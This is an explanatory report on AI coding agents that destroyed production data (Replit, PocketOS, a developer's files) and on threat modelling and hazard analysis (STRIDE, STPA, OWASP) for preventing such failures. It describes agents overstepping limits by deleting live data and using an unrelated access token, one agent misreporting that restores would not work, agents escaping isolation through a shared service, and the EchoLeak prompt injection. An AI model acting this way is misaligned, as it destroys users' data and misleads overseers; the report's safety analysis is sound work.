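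The January incident is a fairer test of the new monitors than the three incidents on which Anthropic reported results for auto mode and the offline monitor. The early Opus 4.6 assumed that the outside machines were part of the exercise but never called its environment simulated, so a monitor that had only learned to distrust talk of simulations would miss the incident. Anthropic could run every monitor on the records of the January incident and the October cases before using any of those records to improve the monitors.

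## Whether the same failures recur at other organisations

Anthropic found its break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one, but lessons don't always reach other companies in time. Agents have repeatedly destroyed production data, the live data that a running service depends on. After one such loss in July 2025, the coding platform Replit separated its customers' test databases from their live ones. PocketOS, which used a different platform, already had a separate test environment in April 2026, when an agent working in that environment deleted the company's live database. A third widely reported case, the loss of a Swedish television series in October 2026, probably didn't involve AI.

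### Replit

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent. He had called a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and SaaStr says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

Replit's agent could reach those records because the app used a single database for both testing and live use, though Lemkin's team had assumed there were two. Replit's platform could restore earlier versions, but according to Fortune (2025) the agent told Lemkin that this would not work. He recovered the data himself.

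The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive as saying that staff worked over the weekend to start separating the databases automatically. The company also improved its restore function, gave the agent the documentation on recovering data and announced a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

Replit now states that its agent cannot modify a production database and can read only a copy of it. The agent can still affect live data in two indirect ways. When a user publishes an app, the agent's changes to the structure of the test database carry over to the live one, so if the agent removed a column, the live data in that column is deleted too. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user's approval. The agent can also reach an outside database whose password is stored in the app's workspace, because the restriction,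 as Replit describes it, covers only production databases that Replit manages.

Even Replit took time to apply the lesson to all its customers. Some older apps, including their published versions, still shared databases with the apps they had been copied from. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after Lemkin's loss.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026.

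The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. When a credential didn't match, it decided to delete a storage volume to fix the problem. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also gave full access to the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent sent Railway one deletion command, and nine seconds later the production database was gone.

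Before the incident, Railway already delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but only when people made them through its dashboard. Its API, the interface that programs use, deleted the volume at once, as Abdelwahab explains on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

The ordinary backups were in the same volume and seemed to have been lost with it, which left Crane with a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday, rental customers arrived to collect cars whose bookings had disappeared, and Crane spent the day reconstructing records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. By 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

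Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to the backups themselves. It also promised to make it clearer what each token can access. Crane had complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating one led customers towards the broadest. If Abdelwahab is right, customers had a safeguard they didn't use, and a better default would address the problem.

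Neither account mentions a change to Cursor, although its instructions had failed too. Crane quotes a rule that forbids, unless the user asks for them, destructive commands in Git, a tool that tracks versions of code. The agent deleted the volume with a web request, which the rule doesn't literally cover. The agent later cited the rule as one it had broken, so it could evidently apply the broader principle when asked.

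Railway also believed it had tested for this kind of failure. When Crane complained on X, its chief executive replied, "We have evals for this." Railway continuously tests its own agent, which holds destructive changes for the user to review. If he meant those tests, they could not have caught another company's agent using the API directly.

### A television series and 614 links

On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*. According to Örn's *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026), the newspaper's unnamed sources blamed the production company for giving the agent access to the server. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown and knew nothing about an agent. The same day, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated AI's role as disputed.

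*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, so editors can recut the season, but its premiere has moved from November to 2027. The broadcaster's investigation is better evidence than unnamed sources, so the case should not count as an agent incident unless stronger evidence emerges that an agent was involved.

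A more relevant case came from a developer in September 2026. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that he asked Claude Code to copy some files, correct the copies and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows folders that were links to his live files. While clearing out the copy, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.

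He had used Git, but the agent also deleted the history Git needed to restore the contents. The account rests on one person's post, which is no longer on Reddit, but the mechanism it describes is plausible and differs from those in both database cases.

| Case | What the agent could reach | Backups | Who fixed what | Would Replit's separation of databases have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | One database for testing and live use | On the platform, though the agent denied that they would work | Replit separated the databases and improved recovery | Yes |
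| PocketOS, April 2026 | The whole hosting account, through a stray token | In the deleted volume; disaster copies elsewhere | Railway delayed deletions through its API | Only in some circumstances |
| Television series, October 2026 | No agent, according to TV4 | Failed | Editors are recutting the raw footage | No |
| Developer's files, September 2026 | Live files, through links in the test copy | Git history deleted with the files | No fix reported | No, because he already had a separate copy |

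### What copying the first fix would have done

Whether PocketOS had the same fault as Replit depends on whether its staging and production environments shared the volume, which neither side settles. The agent wrote afterwards that it had not checked. If they shared it, separate databases would have prevented the loss. Otherwise, the agent used a powerful token to delete the wrong volume, and a second database would have made no difference.

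A broader version of Replit's fix would have worked in either case. Replit's agent has its own database to practise on and lacks permission to change the live one. A company that learned from Lemkin's loss only to keep a test copy would have missed the restriction on permissions, as the developer with the 614 links discovered.

Railway's fix might not have helped Lemkin either. It delays the deletion of a whole storage volume, but a command run inside a database can erase records while leaving the volume in place. Replit's current instructions make the same distinction. A customer has seven days to ask for a removed database back, but recovers deleted rows by restoring the database to an earlier moment. Replit keeps 7 or 28 days of history for this, depending on the plan.

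Lemkin and Crane also both had reason to believe that their data was lost when it was recoverable, Lemkin because the agent misinformed him and Crane because Railway's dashboard showed no backups. Neither deletion safeguard addresses this problem. Replit responded by giving its agent better documentation. A PocketOS engineer could not have learned about Railway's disaster copies from that documentation, so each hosting company has to apply this lesson separately.

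### Where the lesson did spread

Lessons spread most reliably when a platform changes what all its customers get. Most of Replit's customers received separate databases, and Railway's customers received the 48-hour delay, whether or not they had heard about Lemkin or read Crane's post. Each change applies only on its own platform, so neither affects files on a developer's own computer.

Some customers also learned directly from the publicity. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway user, sungkhum, asked the company what it would do about the faults Crane had described. Someone in the discussion had added separate backups to a project after reading Crane's post. Separate backups protect against many causes of loss, including human error. Another participant thought customers would be fine as long as they didn't leave a powerful key in a random file, but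 that precaution protects against little beyond a repeat of the PocketOS incident.

These few comments can't show how many of Railway's customers changed anything, but in them one person drew a much broader lesson than another from the same public account.

Other deletions are harder to interpret. Days after reading about Lemkin's case, Vanlightly came across another in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files. Few companies could have changed their products by then, so the second case does not show a failure to learn. Crane lists several earlier complaints about Cursor, including one about an agent that carried on after the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in that case. But Crane compiled the list to criticise the company and gives little detail, so it is more useful for finding incidents to investigate than for counting repeated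 failures.

### What incident collections can show

Public collections of incidents are good evidence that a kind of failure happens, and that it happens in more than one place. They are much weaker evidence of its causes, which determine whether an earlier safeguard would have helped.

The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task and reports significant data loss, but omits the token, the missing delay and the later recovery. A reader could reasonably conclude that PocketOS needed a smarter agent, but the one safeguard Railway added did not depend on the agent's intelligence.

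News reports can also get basic facts wrong. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which is included in the AI Incident Database, dates the deletion to Friday, 25 April. But 25 April was a Saturday, and Crane's account puts the deletion on the 24th. That error matters little here, but the television case shows how a larger one can spread. Prada's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (2026) gives TV4's explanation in its subheading but repeats the claim about an agent in its body. An incident collection that relied on the body would add a deletion by an agent that may not have existed.

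Broad labels can also make different failures look like repeats. Ezell and colleagues give an example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. Both appear as collisions with similar injuries, but in one the car mishandled another vehicle's sudden braking, and in the other it misread a stop sign.

Their paper also lists what an investigator would need, and even the unusually full record on PocketOS lacks much of it. Crane published the command, the purpose of the token and the agent's explanation, but the record has no log of the agent's reasoning as it chose the token, no full list of the tools and permissions that Cursor gave it, and no exact version of the harness. The agent wrote its "confession" only after Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, and AISI's replays showed that what a model says when questioned can differ from what it does during a task.

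The right remedy could depend on the agent's missing reasoning. Clearer labels might have stopped the agent if it believed the volume held only test data, but they would not have helped if it recognised the production volume and carried on. Written reasoning would help to distinguish these two explanations, although Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

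Security reports can leave out just as much. In 2025, researchers reported a flaw, EchoLeak, that let a malicious email with hidden instructions make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a user's private data. Microsoft then fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could identify likely causes from the public advisories, such as filters that failed to detect the instructions, but could not determine how Copilot had processed the email or whether the fix dealt with the cause. Another company with a similar assistant would learn that malicious emails are a risk, but not which defence works.

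Some of the evidence is also kept only briefly. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and kept nothing for some customers under separate agreements. They recommend longer storage for agents that handle money or other sensitive tasks. Without it, a company that notices the damage two months later may have no records left to investigate.

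No incident collection records the deletions that companies avoided by learning from another company's incident. Suppose 1,000 companies give agents access to a live database, and 900 of them remove that access after reading about the Replit incident. The remaining 100 then use their agents ten times as much. If the risk is proportional to use, the number of deletions stays the same, even though 90% of the companies learned the lesson. To distinguish this from a case where no company learned anything, researchers would need to know how many companies run agents with such access and how much they use them.

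### Duties to report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but current duties cover only part of the problem. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the authorities. Under a draft of the accompanying code of practice, which Ezell and colleagues discuss, these reports would include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. At that stage, the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to use.

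California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. As enacted, the law focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a deleted booking database would almost certainly fall outside it. The EU's definition includes serious harm to property, which might cover a large enough loss of data.

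Both laws place these duties on the model's developer, which in the PocketOS case would be Anthropic. But the useful fix came from Railway, which would have had no duty to report under either provision. The stray token belonged to PocketOS, and Anthropic might have known less about it than readers of Crane's post did.

The reports also go to officials, not to other companies. California exempts individual reports from public-records requests and provides for anonymised annual summaries from 2027. A summary could reveal a trend, but a hosting company needs details, such as that an API lacked a delay that the dashboard had. The Paris Call of November 2026 adds a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. These alerts would help hosting companies only if they reach those companies and describe how the incident happened.

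So far, the most useful technical details about deleted databases have come from an angry customer and from companies defending their reputations. Companies might be more candid if they could report incidents to regulators confidentially, since they may hesitate to publish their own mistakes. But regulators would then have to pass on the technical lessons themselves.

### Variants of patched software flaws

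Software security has a longer record of repeated failures. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, tracks zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. Stone's *The State of 0-Day in-the-Wild Exploitation* describes how the team analysed the root cause of each zero-day exploited in 2020, then looked for variants, or related flaws elsewhere. The table combines the 2020 count with two counts for 2022.

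| Period | Exploited zero-days detected | Closely related to flaws already known |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| January to mid-June 2022 | 18 | At least 9 (50%) |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 (41%) |

*A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) concludes that more thorough investigation and patching might have prevented a quarter of that year's cases. Stone (2022) reached a similar conclusion about at least half of those in early 2022. With so few cases, the difference between the full years could easily be due to chance, so the counts don't establish that patching got worse.

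Some repairs were so narrow that attackers needed to change only a line or two of code to get a working exploit again, according to Stone, quoted in WeLiveSecurity (2021). One flaw in Internet Explorer was a variant of three earlier ones that attackers had already used. The problem recurred even though Microsoft had full access to the code, a real attack to learn from and a way to update its users' browsers.

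A smaller figure is the most comparable with agent incidents, because it counts only repeats that followed an actual incident. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* reports that more than 20% of the 2022 cases, so at least nine, were variants of zero-days that attackers had exploited in 2020 or 2021. The other variants were related to flaws that someone had reported, whether or not anyone had used them in an attack.

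These percentages don't measure how often patches fail, because the counts exclude the many flaws that software makers repair and that never return in another form. Perfect patches might also have prevented fewer than 41% of the attacks in 2022, because some attackers would have found another way in.

The comparison with agents is strongest in how fixes fail. A patch that blocks one exploit is like a rule that blocks one deletion command, and Project Zero's remedy for both would be to find the root cause and look for other places where it applies. At Railway, that would have meant starting with the dashboard's delay and checking which other deletion methods lacked one.

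The comparison with software vulnerabilities holds less well for how often failures repeat. Attackers study patches to find variants, which probably raises the share of repeats, whereas agents don't delete the wrong volume by searching for gaps in earlier fixes. But a browser patch only has to work in one maker's product, while a lesson about agents has to be applied by companies with different tools, databases and hosting, which could make repeats more common. These differences have opposite effects, so Project Zero's percentages can't be used to forecast how often agent failures will repeat.

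### Airlines, railways and mines

Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin used the accident costs of large US freight railways from 1975 to 2001 to compare how much railways learned from their own accidents and from those of other railways. Railways learned more from their own experience when their accident rates were close to the level they aimed for, and more from other railways when their rates were far above or below it. A company that thinks its AI agents are performing about as expected may therefore pay little attention to a deletion by another company's agent.

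Peter Madsen's study of US coal mining from 1983 to 2006 found that mining organisations learned to prevent disasters both from their own past disasters and from those at other mines. Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan studied US airlines and found that those whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes tended to have fewer of them later, though this applied mainly to specialist airlines. They argue that varied causes lead airlines to investigate more deeply instead of just blaming the pilot. Generalist airlines learned more from the experience of others.

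These results make it reasonable to expect that companies can learn from one another's agent incidents. But airlines, railways and mines had advantages that companies using agents lack. Government bodies collected these industries' accident records under common rules, and investigators published detailed findings about serious accidents. The equipment also changed slowly enough for old lessons to remain relevant, whereas a company may replace the model behind its agent several times in a year.

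Researchers could also relate those accidents to the amount of flying, rail traffic or mining, but collections of agent incidents lack a comparable measure of activity. Hosting companies could supply one for deletions. During its 48-hour delay, Railway could count how many deletions came through the API and how many of these were cancelled by customers. A cancelled deletion is often a near miss, so comparing the share cancelled across thousands of customers before and after a well-known incident would show whether they had learned from it.

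## What threat modelling and hazard analysis add

A company can look for ways its agent might fail before an incident reveals them. Threat modelling is a structured search for what could go wrong in a system and who or what could cause it. Hazard analysis, its counterpart in safety engineering, works back from losses to the unsafe actions that could lead to them. Both can uncover types of failure that nobody has yet experienced, but analysts miss a great deal. Student teams using STRIDE, a popular threat-modelling method, found only about a third of the relevant threats on its checklist. An analysis can still help with the threats it misses if it leads the company to limit the damage an agent can do, whatever the cause.

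### STRIDE

Microsoft developed STRIDE and named it after the initials of six categories of threat. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, describe four steps:

1. Draw a diagram of how data moves between the system's users, programs and data stores, and write down any assumptions about security.
2. Decide which categories apply to each part. All six apply to a program, for example, but only spoofing and repudiation apply to a user.
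3. Work through a checklist of specific threats in each category, discarding those that the assumptions rule out.
4. Document the remaining threats, including how to prevent or detect them.

The table applies the six categories to the architecture firm's agent.

| Category | Question |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could someone pose as an employee and give the agent a task? |
| Tampering | Could someone change a file so that it contains instructions for the agent? |
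| Repudiation | Could someone order a deletion and later deny it, because the log names only the agent? |
| Information disclosure | Could someone get the agent to reveal a confidential drawing? |
| Denial of service | Could someone keep the agent so busy that nobody else can use the file server? |
| Elevation of privilege | Could a trainee use the agent to open folders that are closed to trainees? |

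Each question is about a person misusing the system. Nobody misused the system in the bridge deletion, so an analyst who applied the categories strictly could miss it. One remedy is to treat the agent as a possible attacker, so that tampering includes its own mistakes.

Researchers have also adapted the categories to AI. In *STRIDE-AI* (2026), tampering includes contaminating a model's training data, and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents. These changes are useful, but the need for them suggests that even general categories reflect the systems their designers knew.

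### STPA

STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, is a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson of MIT has developed since 2004. *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) states that STPA, like any other hazard analysis, aims to identify the scenarios that lead to losses so that engineers can eliminate or control them. Older methods mostly look for components that could fail. STPA is based on a different theory of accidents, so it also covers those in which all the components work as designed but interact unsafely.

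The method has four steps:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss if conditions are bad enough.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, identify the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
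4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur. The controller may decide badly or receive wrong feedback, the command may not arrive, or the system may respond to it in the wrong way.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, illustrate them with an engineer who can roll back a faulty software release to the previous version:

- Omitted: the engineer doesn't roll back, although the service is returning errors.
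- Given when harmful: the engineer rolls back to a version that no longer works with the rest of the system.
- Badly timed or ordered: the engineer rolls back long after the errors began.
- Stopped too soon or continued too long: the engineer stops the rollback partway, which, as the STAMP Workshop (2026) points out, leaves part of the service running the faulty version.

An investigator who starts from an agent's log will most easily notice a command the agent should not have given. An omitted command leaves no entry, so asking about omissions for every command is one of the method's main advantages.

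### A coding agent with a production credential

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent in its test environment. The agent also has a credential for the live service because it sometimes has to migrate live customer records to a new format.

The company wants to avoid two losses: permanently losing customer records and leaving customers unable to use the service. One hazard is that the only copy of the live records is somewhere the agent can destroy it. Another is that the live records are in a state the service can't read.

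In the control structure, engineers give the agent tasks and can order it to stop. The agent sends commands to the hosting platform, which changes the stored data. The platform replies to the agent, and the engineers see the agent's reports and any alerts from the platform.

| How the action is unsafe | What the agent does | Why it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | Starts a migration without making a backup | It assumes that last night's automatic backup worked |
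| Given when harmful | Deletes the live storage volume | It thinks the volume belongs to the test environment |
| Badly ordered | Deletes the old records before checking the new ones | The platform reports success as soon as copying begins |
| Stopped too soon | Abandons a migration halfway | It reaches its time limit |
| Continued too long | Keeps removing expired accounts until it reaches active ones | The task gives no stopping point |

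The last step is to turn these scenarios into constraints. If the company skipped the analysis and its agent deleted the live volume along with the backups stored on it, as happened to PocketOS, that incident would suggest only some of the same constraints.

| Constraint | Would the deletion have suggested it? |
|---|---|
| The agent's credential can't delete live volumes | Yes |
| The platform delays every deletion by 48 hours | Yes |
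| Backups are out of the credential's reach | Yes |
| An engineer receives a notice of every pending deletion | No, it comes from examining the feedback |
| A migration can't start until the platform has successfully restored a recent backup | No, it comes from the omitted backup |
| A separate program compares the old and new records before anyone can delete the old ones | No, it comes from the badly ordered deletion |
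| The platform either finishes a migration or returns the records to their earlier state | No, it comes from the abandoned migration |
| A clean-up stops at the number of accounts an engineer approved | No, it comes from the clean-up that continued too long |

The notice matters because a delay achieves little if nobody knows that a deletion is pending. USENIX, a computing association, published an account by Google's engineers of a similar failure in 2021. Google had software that reduced a service's quota of computing resources when the service used less than its share. The software received wrong usage figures for a critical service and calculated a quota that was far too small. Google delayed such reductions for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but the system sent no notice of the pending change, and the reduction caused a major outage when it took effect.

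After the deletion, a good investigator might derive all eight constraints by asking what could go wrong with the agent's other commands, but that would be doing the hazard analysis late. The example is also invented to illustrate the method, so it can't show how often real analysts would think of the right scenarios.

### How much analysts find

Scandariato and colleagues measured how well teams find threats using STRIDE. Over two years, 41 computer science students in ten teams analysed all or part of a digital newspaper system. On average, a team identified 21 valid threats, missed 39 and reported 5 that were wrong. Teams found an average of 36% of the valid threats. They found 1.8 valid threats an hour, or 0.9 counting the time spent writing them up. In the third year, 16 more students analysed a version with security controls and found 31% of the valid threats.

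Each team found between 8 and 53 valid threats, and teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. A company that relies on a single team may therefore miss many threats. Professionals might do better than students, although these students had more training than was usual at Microsoft.

Even 36% probably overstates the share of threats STRIDE reveals. The researchers counted a threat as valid or missed only if it was on STRIDE's own checklist, so the figure excludes threats that the checklist lacks.

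The analysis seemed to make the students more thorough. Before using STRIDE, the four third-year teams wrote rules about who could create, request or update information, but none about who could delete it. Afterwards, they added layers of protection, such as audits and encryption. Scandariato and colleagues don't say whether the new rules covered deletion, and the study had no comparison group, so it's unclear how much the students would have improved just by thinking about security for longer.

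In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) provide the closest equivalent for AI agents. They analysed a Google protocol that lets agents make purchases and whose specification already treats AI agents as potential attackers. Using MAESTRO, a threat-modelling framework for systems with several agents, they listed 48 threats. They then gave STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis, descriptions of five ways to deploy the protocol.

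STRIDE-GPT produced 124 threat scenarios, which together fully covered 19 of the 48 threats, partly covered 13 and missed 16. Two outside experts confirmed that those 16 were valid and distinct. The tool missed only one of the nine threats involving false authority, which resembles STRIDE's spoofing category, but it missed four of the seven involving accountability, where nobody can establish afterwards who was responsible for a transaction. Agent developers would therefore probably benefit from combining STRIDE with a method designed for agents.

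Listing a threat doesn't guarantee that anyone can detect it. Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner to look for the threats in their catalogue. It found 14 of the 18 instances of these threats in the test systems.

Most evidence on STPA comes from comparisons with older methods. One is fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Another is failure modes and effects analysis, which works out the consequences of each component failing. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) had 21 students apply these methods and STPA to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. STPA yielded more distinct safety requirements but took the students longer. The experiment compared the methods only with one another, so it doesn't show how many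 requirements all three missed.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe another comparison, in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft wheel brake and identified hazards that a standard aviation process had omitted, especially ones involving software and people. Leveson created STPA, so independent reviews are stronger evidence. Teikari, who reviewed four methods for the Finnish research centre VTT in 2014, also found that in some systems STPA had revealed faults that the traditional methods had overlooked.

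Google has used STPA on its own software since 2020. Klein and colleagues describe how it revealed a design flaw in a system that adds road closures to Google Maps. The system compared each new list of closures with the previous list and sent Maps only the differences. If a closure failed to reach Maps, it would be in both lists at the next comparison, so the system would never send it again. Maps would then have directed drivers onto a closed road even though every component worked as designed. Google fixed the flaw before it caused an incident. Klein and colleagues say the analysis took 26 hours of engineering time, whereas a repair after launch would have taken months.

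Larger analyses take more work. Google's engineers told USENIX readers that they had found hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems, and that each analysis took several engineer-weeks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two Google engineers working part-time for five months identified defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement benefits from hindsight, and Google does not report which scenarios its analysts missed or what an ordinary design review would have found. Google also found that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure.

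### From hazards to enforced rules

Researchers have only recently begun applying STPA to AI agents. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain, which reveals the reason for the appointment.

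Doshi and colleagues began with what each affected person values. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. The other people at the meeting value timely notice, so another loss is a delay in telling them. From these losses, the researchers derived two rules that software outside the model could enforce:

- An email may not contain any information that its recipient isn't entitled to see.
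- After each change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to every attendee.

Analysts have to consider these rules together, because the second requires an email that could break the first. A developer who added the second rule after complaints about late notices could easily create a privacy problem.

The researchers then built a logical model of the agent in Alloy, a language whose software can check every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences in which private information reached an outsider. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people.

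This is a stronger guarantee than any number of clean test runs, but it applies to the model, not to a working agent, and it depends on private information being labelled correctly. Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow task because precise requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent. A company could probably enforce such rules on a few critical actions of a coding agent, such as deletion, but not on everything the agent might do from a command line.

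The largest AI developers have published little about how they search for hazards. In 2025, Mylius found that their safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic method. Mylius also applied STPA to a published safety plan for an AI research agent and identified causes of failure that the plan had not addressed, including commercial pressure to delay a shutdown.

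### The OWASP list

A company without time for its own analysis can start from a published list. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, released a Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. The first entry, agent goal hijack, covers hidden instructions that divert an agent from its task, for example by making an office assistant steal data. Other entries include tool misuse, abuse of an agent's identity and privileges, and cascading failures.

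Much of the list comes from experience. OWASP (2025) describes the entries as a response to risks that agents had already shown. OODA Loop's *The Real-World Attacks Behind OWASP Agentic AI Top 10* includes an account from security researchers who discovered two of the attacks the list cites. Hundreds of experts contributed, so some entries may also reflect their judgement about what could happen next.

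Such a list helps spread lessons between companies, including those that never read about the original incidents, but it is less useful for anticipating new types of failure. A heading as broad as "tool misuse" will fit almost any future incident, but a developer can't tell from it what to prevent.

A fairer test would measure whether the list helps people predict specific failures. Researchers could take a deployment that later had an incident and describe it to two groups of analysts unfamiliar with that incident, giving only one group the list. They could then count how many analysts in each group identified the mechanism of the failure.

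### Limits on consequences

Most safeguards reduce the chance of harm from a particular cause, but some limit the damage when something goes wrong. These include reversible actions, isolation, backups the agent can't reach, and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires.

The argument for these limits is that they don't require anyone to predict the cause. Suppose the architecture firm can expect three destructive mistakes a year, each costing $200,000 in lost drawings. If it identifies the causes of two and eliminates them, it still loses $200,000 a year to the third. A separate nightly backup would instead limit the loss from each mistake to a day's work, say $5,000, or $15,000 for all three, including the one whose cause nobody knows.

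The firm still has to anticipate the kind of loss, because a backup can't retrieve a leaked drawing and may not help with a small error that goes unnoticed until the last good copy has expired. But there are far fewer kinds of loss than causes. The firm could list the kinds it faces on one page, and the list would change little when it replaced its agent. Starting from losses, as STPA does, is therefore a good way to choose limits.

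In *Remediation*, Vanlightly borrows several forms of reversibility from databases, such as keeping every earlier version of the data or recording each operation before carrying it out. He argues that recovery may need to happen outside the agent, because whatever misled the agent can also spoil its attempt to repair the damage. In the Gemini CLI case, the agent failed to create a folder but believed it had succeeded. It then moved the user's files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to undo the change, it looked for the files in that same folder.

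Some actions can't be undone. Partnership on AI includes payments and sent messages among them, and recommends several layers of checks before, during and between an agent's actions. Least privilege has a similar gap, because an agent can do harm with permissions it needs. The calendar agent revealed the medical appointment through email, which it needed for its job.

Limits can also fail. OpenAI's agents got around their isolation through an internal service that they shared, and PocketOS's ordinary backups were on the same volume as the data. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated a related weakness in a test version of a payment platform that serves many shops. The platform stored all the shops' payment approvals together without recording which shop each belonged to. One shop could therefore obtain a payment credential belonging to another shop's customer, even though all the cryptographic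 signatures were valid.

Adding a second barrier helps much less if both barriers depend on the same service. Suppose two barriers each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together in one case in 10,000. But if half of each barrier's failures come from a flaw in a service they share, both fail together in about one case in 200, or 50 times as often.

An analyst should therefore examine each limit like the rest of the system, and ask what it shares with the agent and the other limits. Known shared services are fairly easy to find this way, but unknown flaws are not, so a company needs limits that would fail for different reasons. An offline backup, for example, would survive even if an agent discovered a new flaw in its sandbox and gained control of every connected machine. The backup would not stop the agent from attacking outsiders, so the company would also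 need limits such as cutting the network connection or keeping valuable passwords off the machines.

### Objections to analysing in advance

Analysts can't list hazards they can't imagine. STPA reduces this problem because analysts ask the same questions about every command in a diagram of the system, including commands that have never caused trouble. But they can miss a command that isn't in the diagram. An analyst who drew OpenAI's hacking evaluations as the company intended them would have shown each agent working alone, and so would not have asked what the agents might tell one another. A diagram based on what the agents could actually reach would have been better, because it would have shown the shared service connected to every agent.

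No one can show that an analysis is complete. Klein and colleagues describe STPA's output as a comprehensive list of the ways a system can suffer a loss, but the list can be comprehensive only for the system shown in the diagram.

Comparing two analyses can give a rough estimate of how many threats both have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. In the same way, if one analysis finds 48 threats and another finds 32, with 24 in common, the estimated total is 48 × 32 / 24, or 64. Together the two analyses have found 56 different threats, so about eight remain.

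In the study of the payment protocol, the researchers' 48 threats included all those that STRIDE-GPT found. The same formula therefore estimates a total of 48, with none left to find, but it assumes that the analyses are independent. Here both used the same description of the protocol and would probably have missed any threat involving something it left out, so they could overlap completely and still be incomplete.

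Incident records are also incomplete, so this objection is a reason to use both sources rather than abandon analysis. The objection is stronger when a developer offers an analysis as proof that its agent is safe.

Systems also change faster than people can analyse them. Google released version 0.2 of its payment protocol in April 2026, and Aviv and colleagues published their analysis in August. Any company that adopted the new version immediately used it for months without that analysis.

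But much of an analysis should still apply when the model changes. A new model with the same credential can delete the same volumes, so the constraint on that credential is still needed. Mylius adds that STPA links each scenario to the actions and losses it concerns, which makes it easier to see what needs revising. Assumptions about the agent's abilities go out of date much sooner. A sandbox that was adequate for one model may have a flaw that only the next model can find. A company can record these assumptions and recheck them whenever it changes the model.

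Automation could make repeating the whole analysis affordable. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats cost as the main obstacle to wider use of STPA, and describes a tool that uses language models for part of the work. The researchers also applied STPA to the tool itself and found hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports sent out with unresolved errors. A company could run such a tool on every new version of its agent, but repeated runs of one model may keep missing the same threats. Using several models would help, as would having someone who knows the deployment check the diagram before the analysis begins.

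## What red-teaming adds

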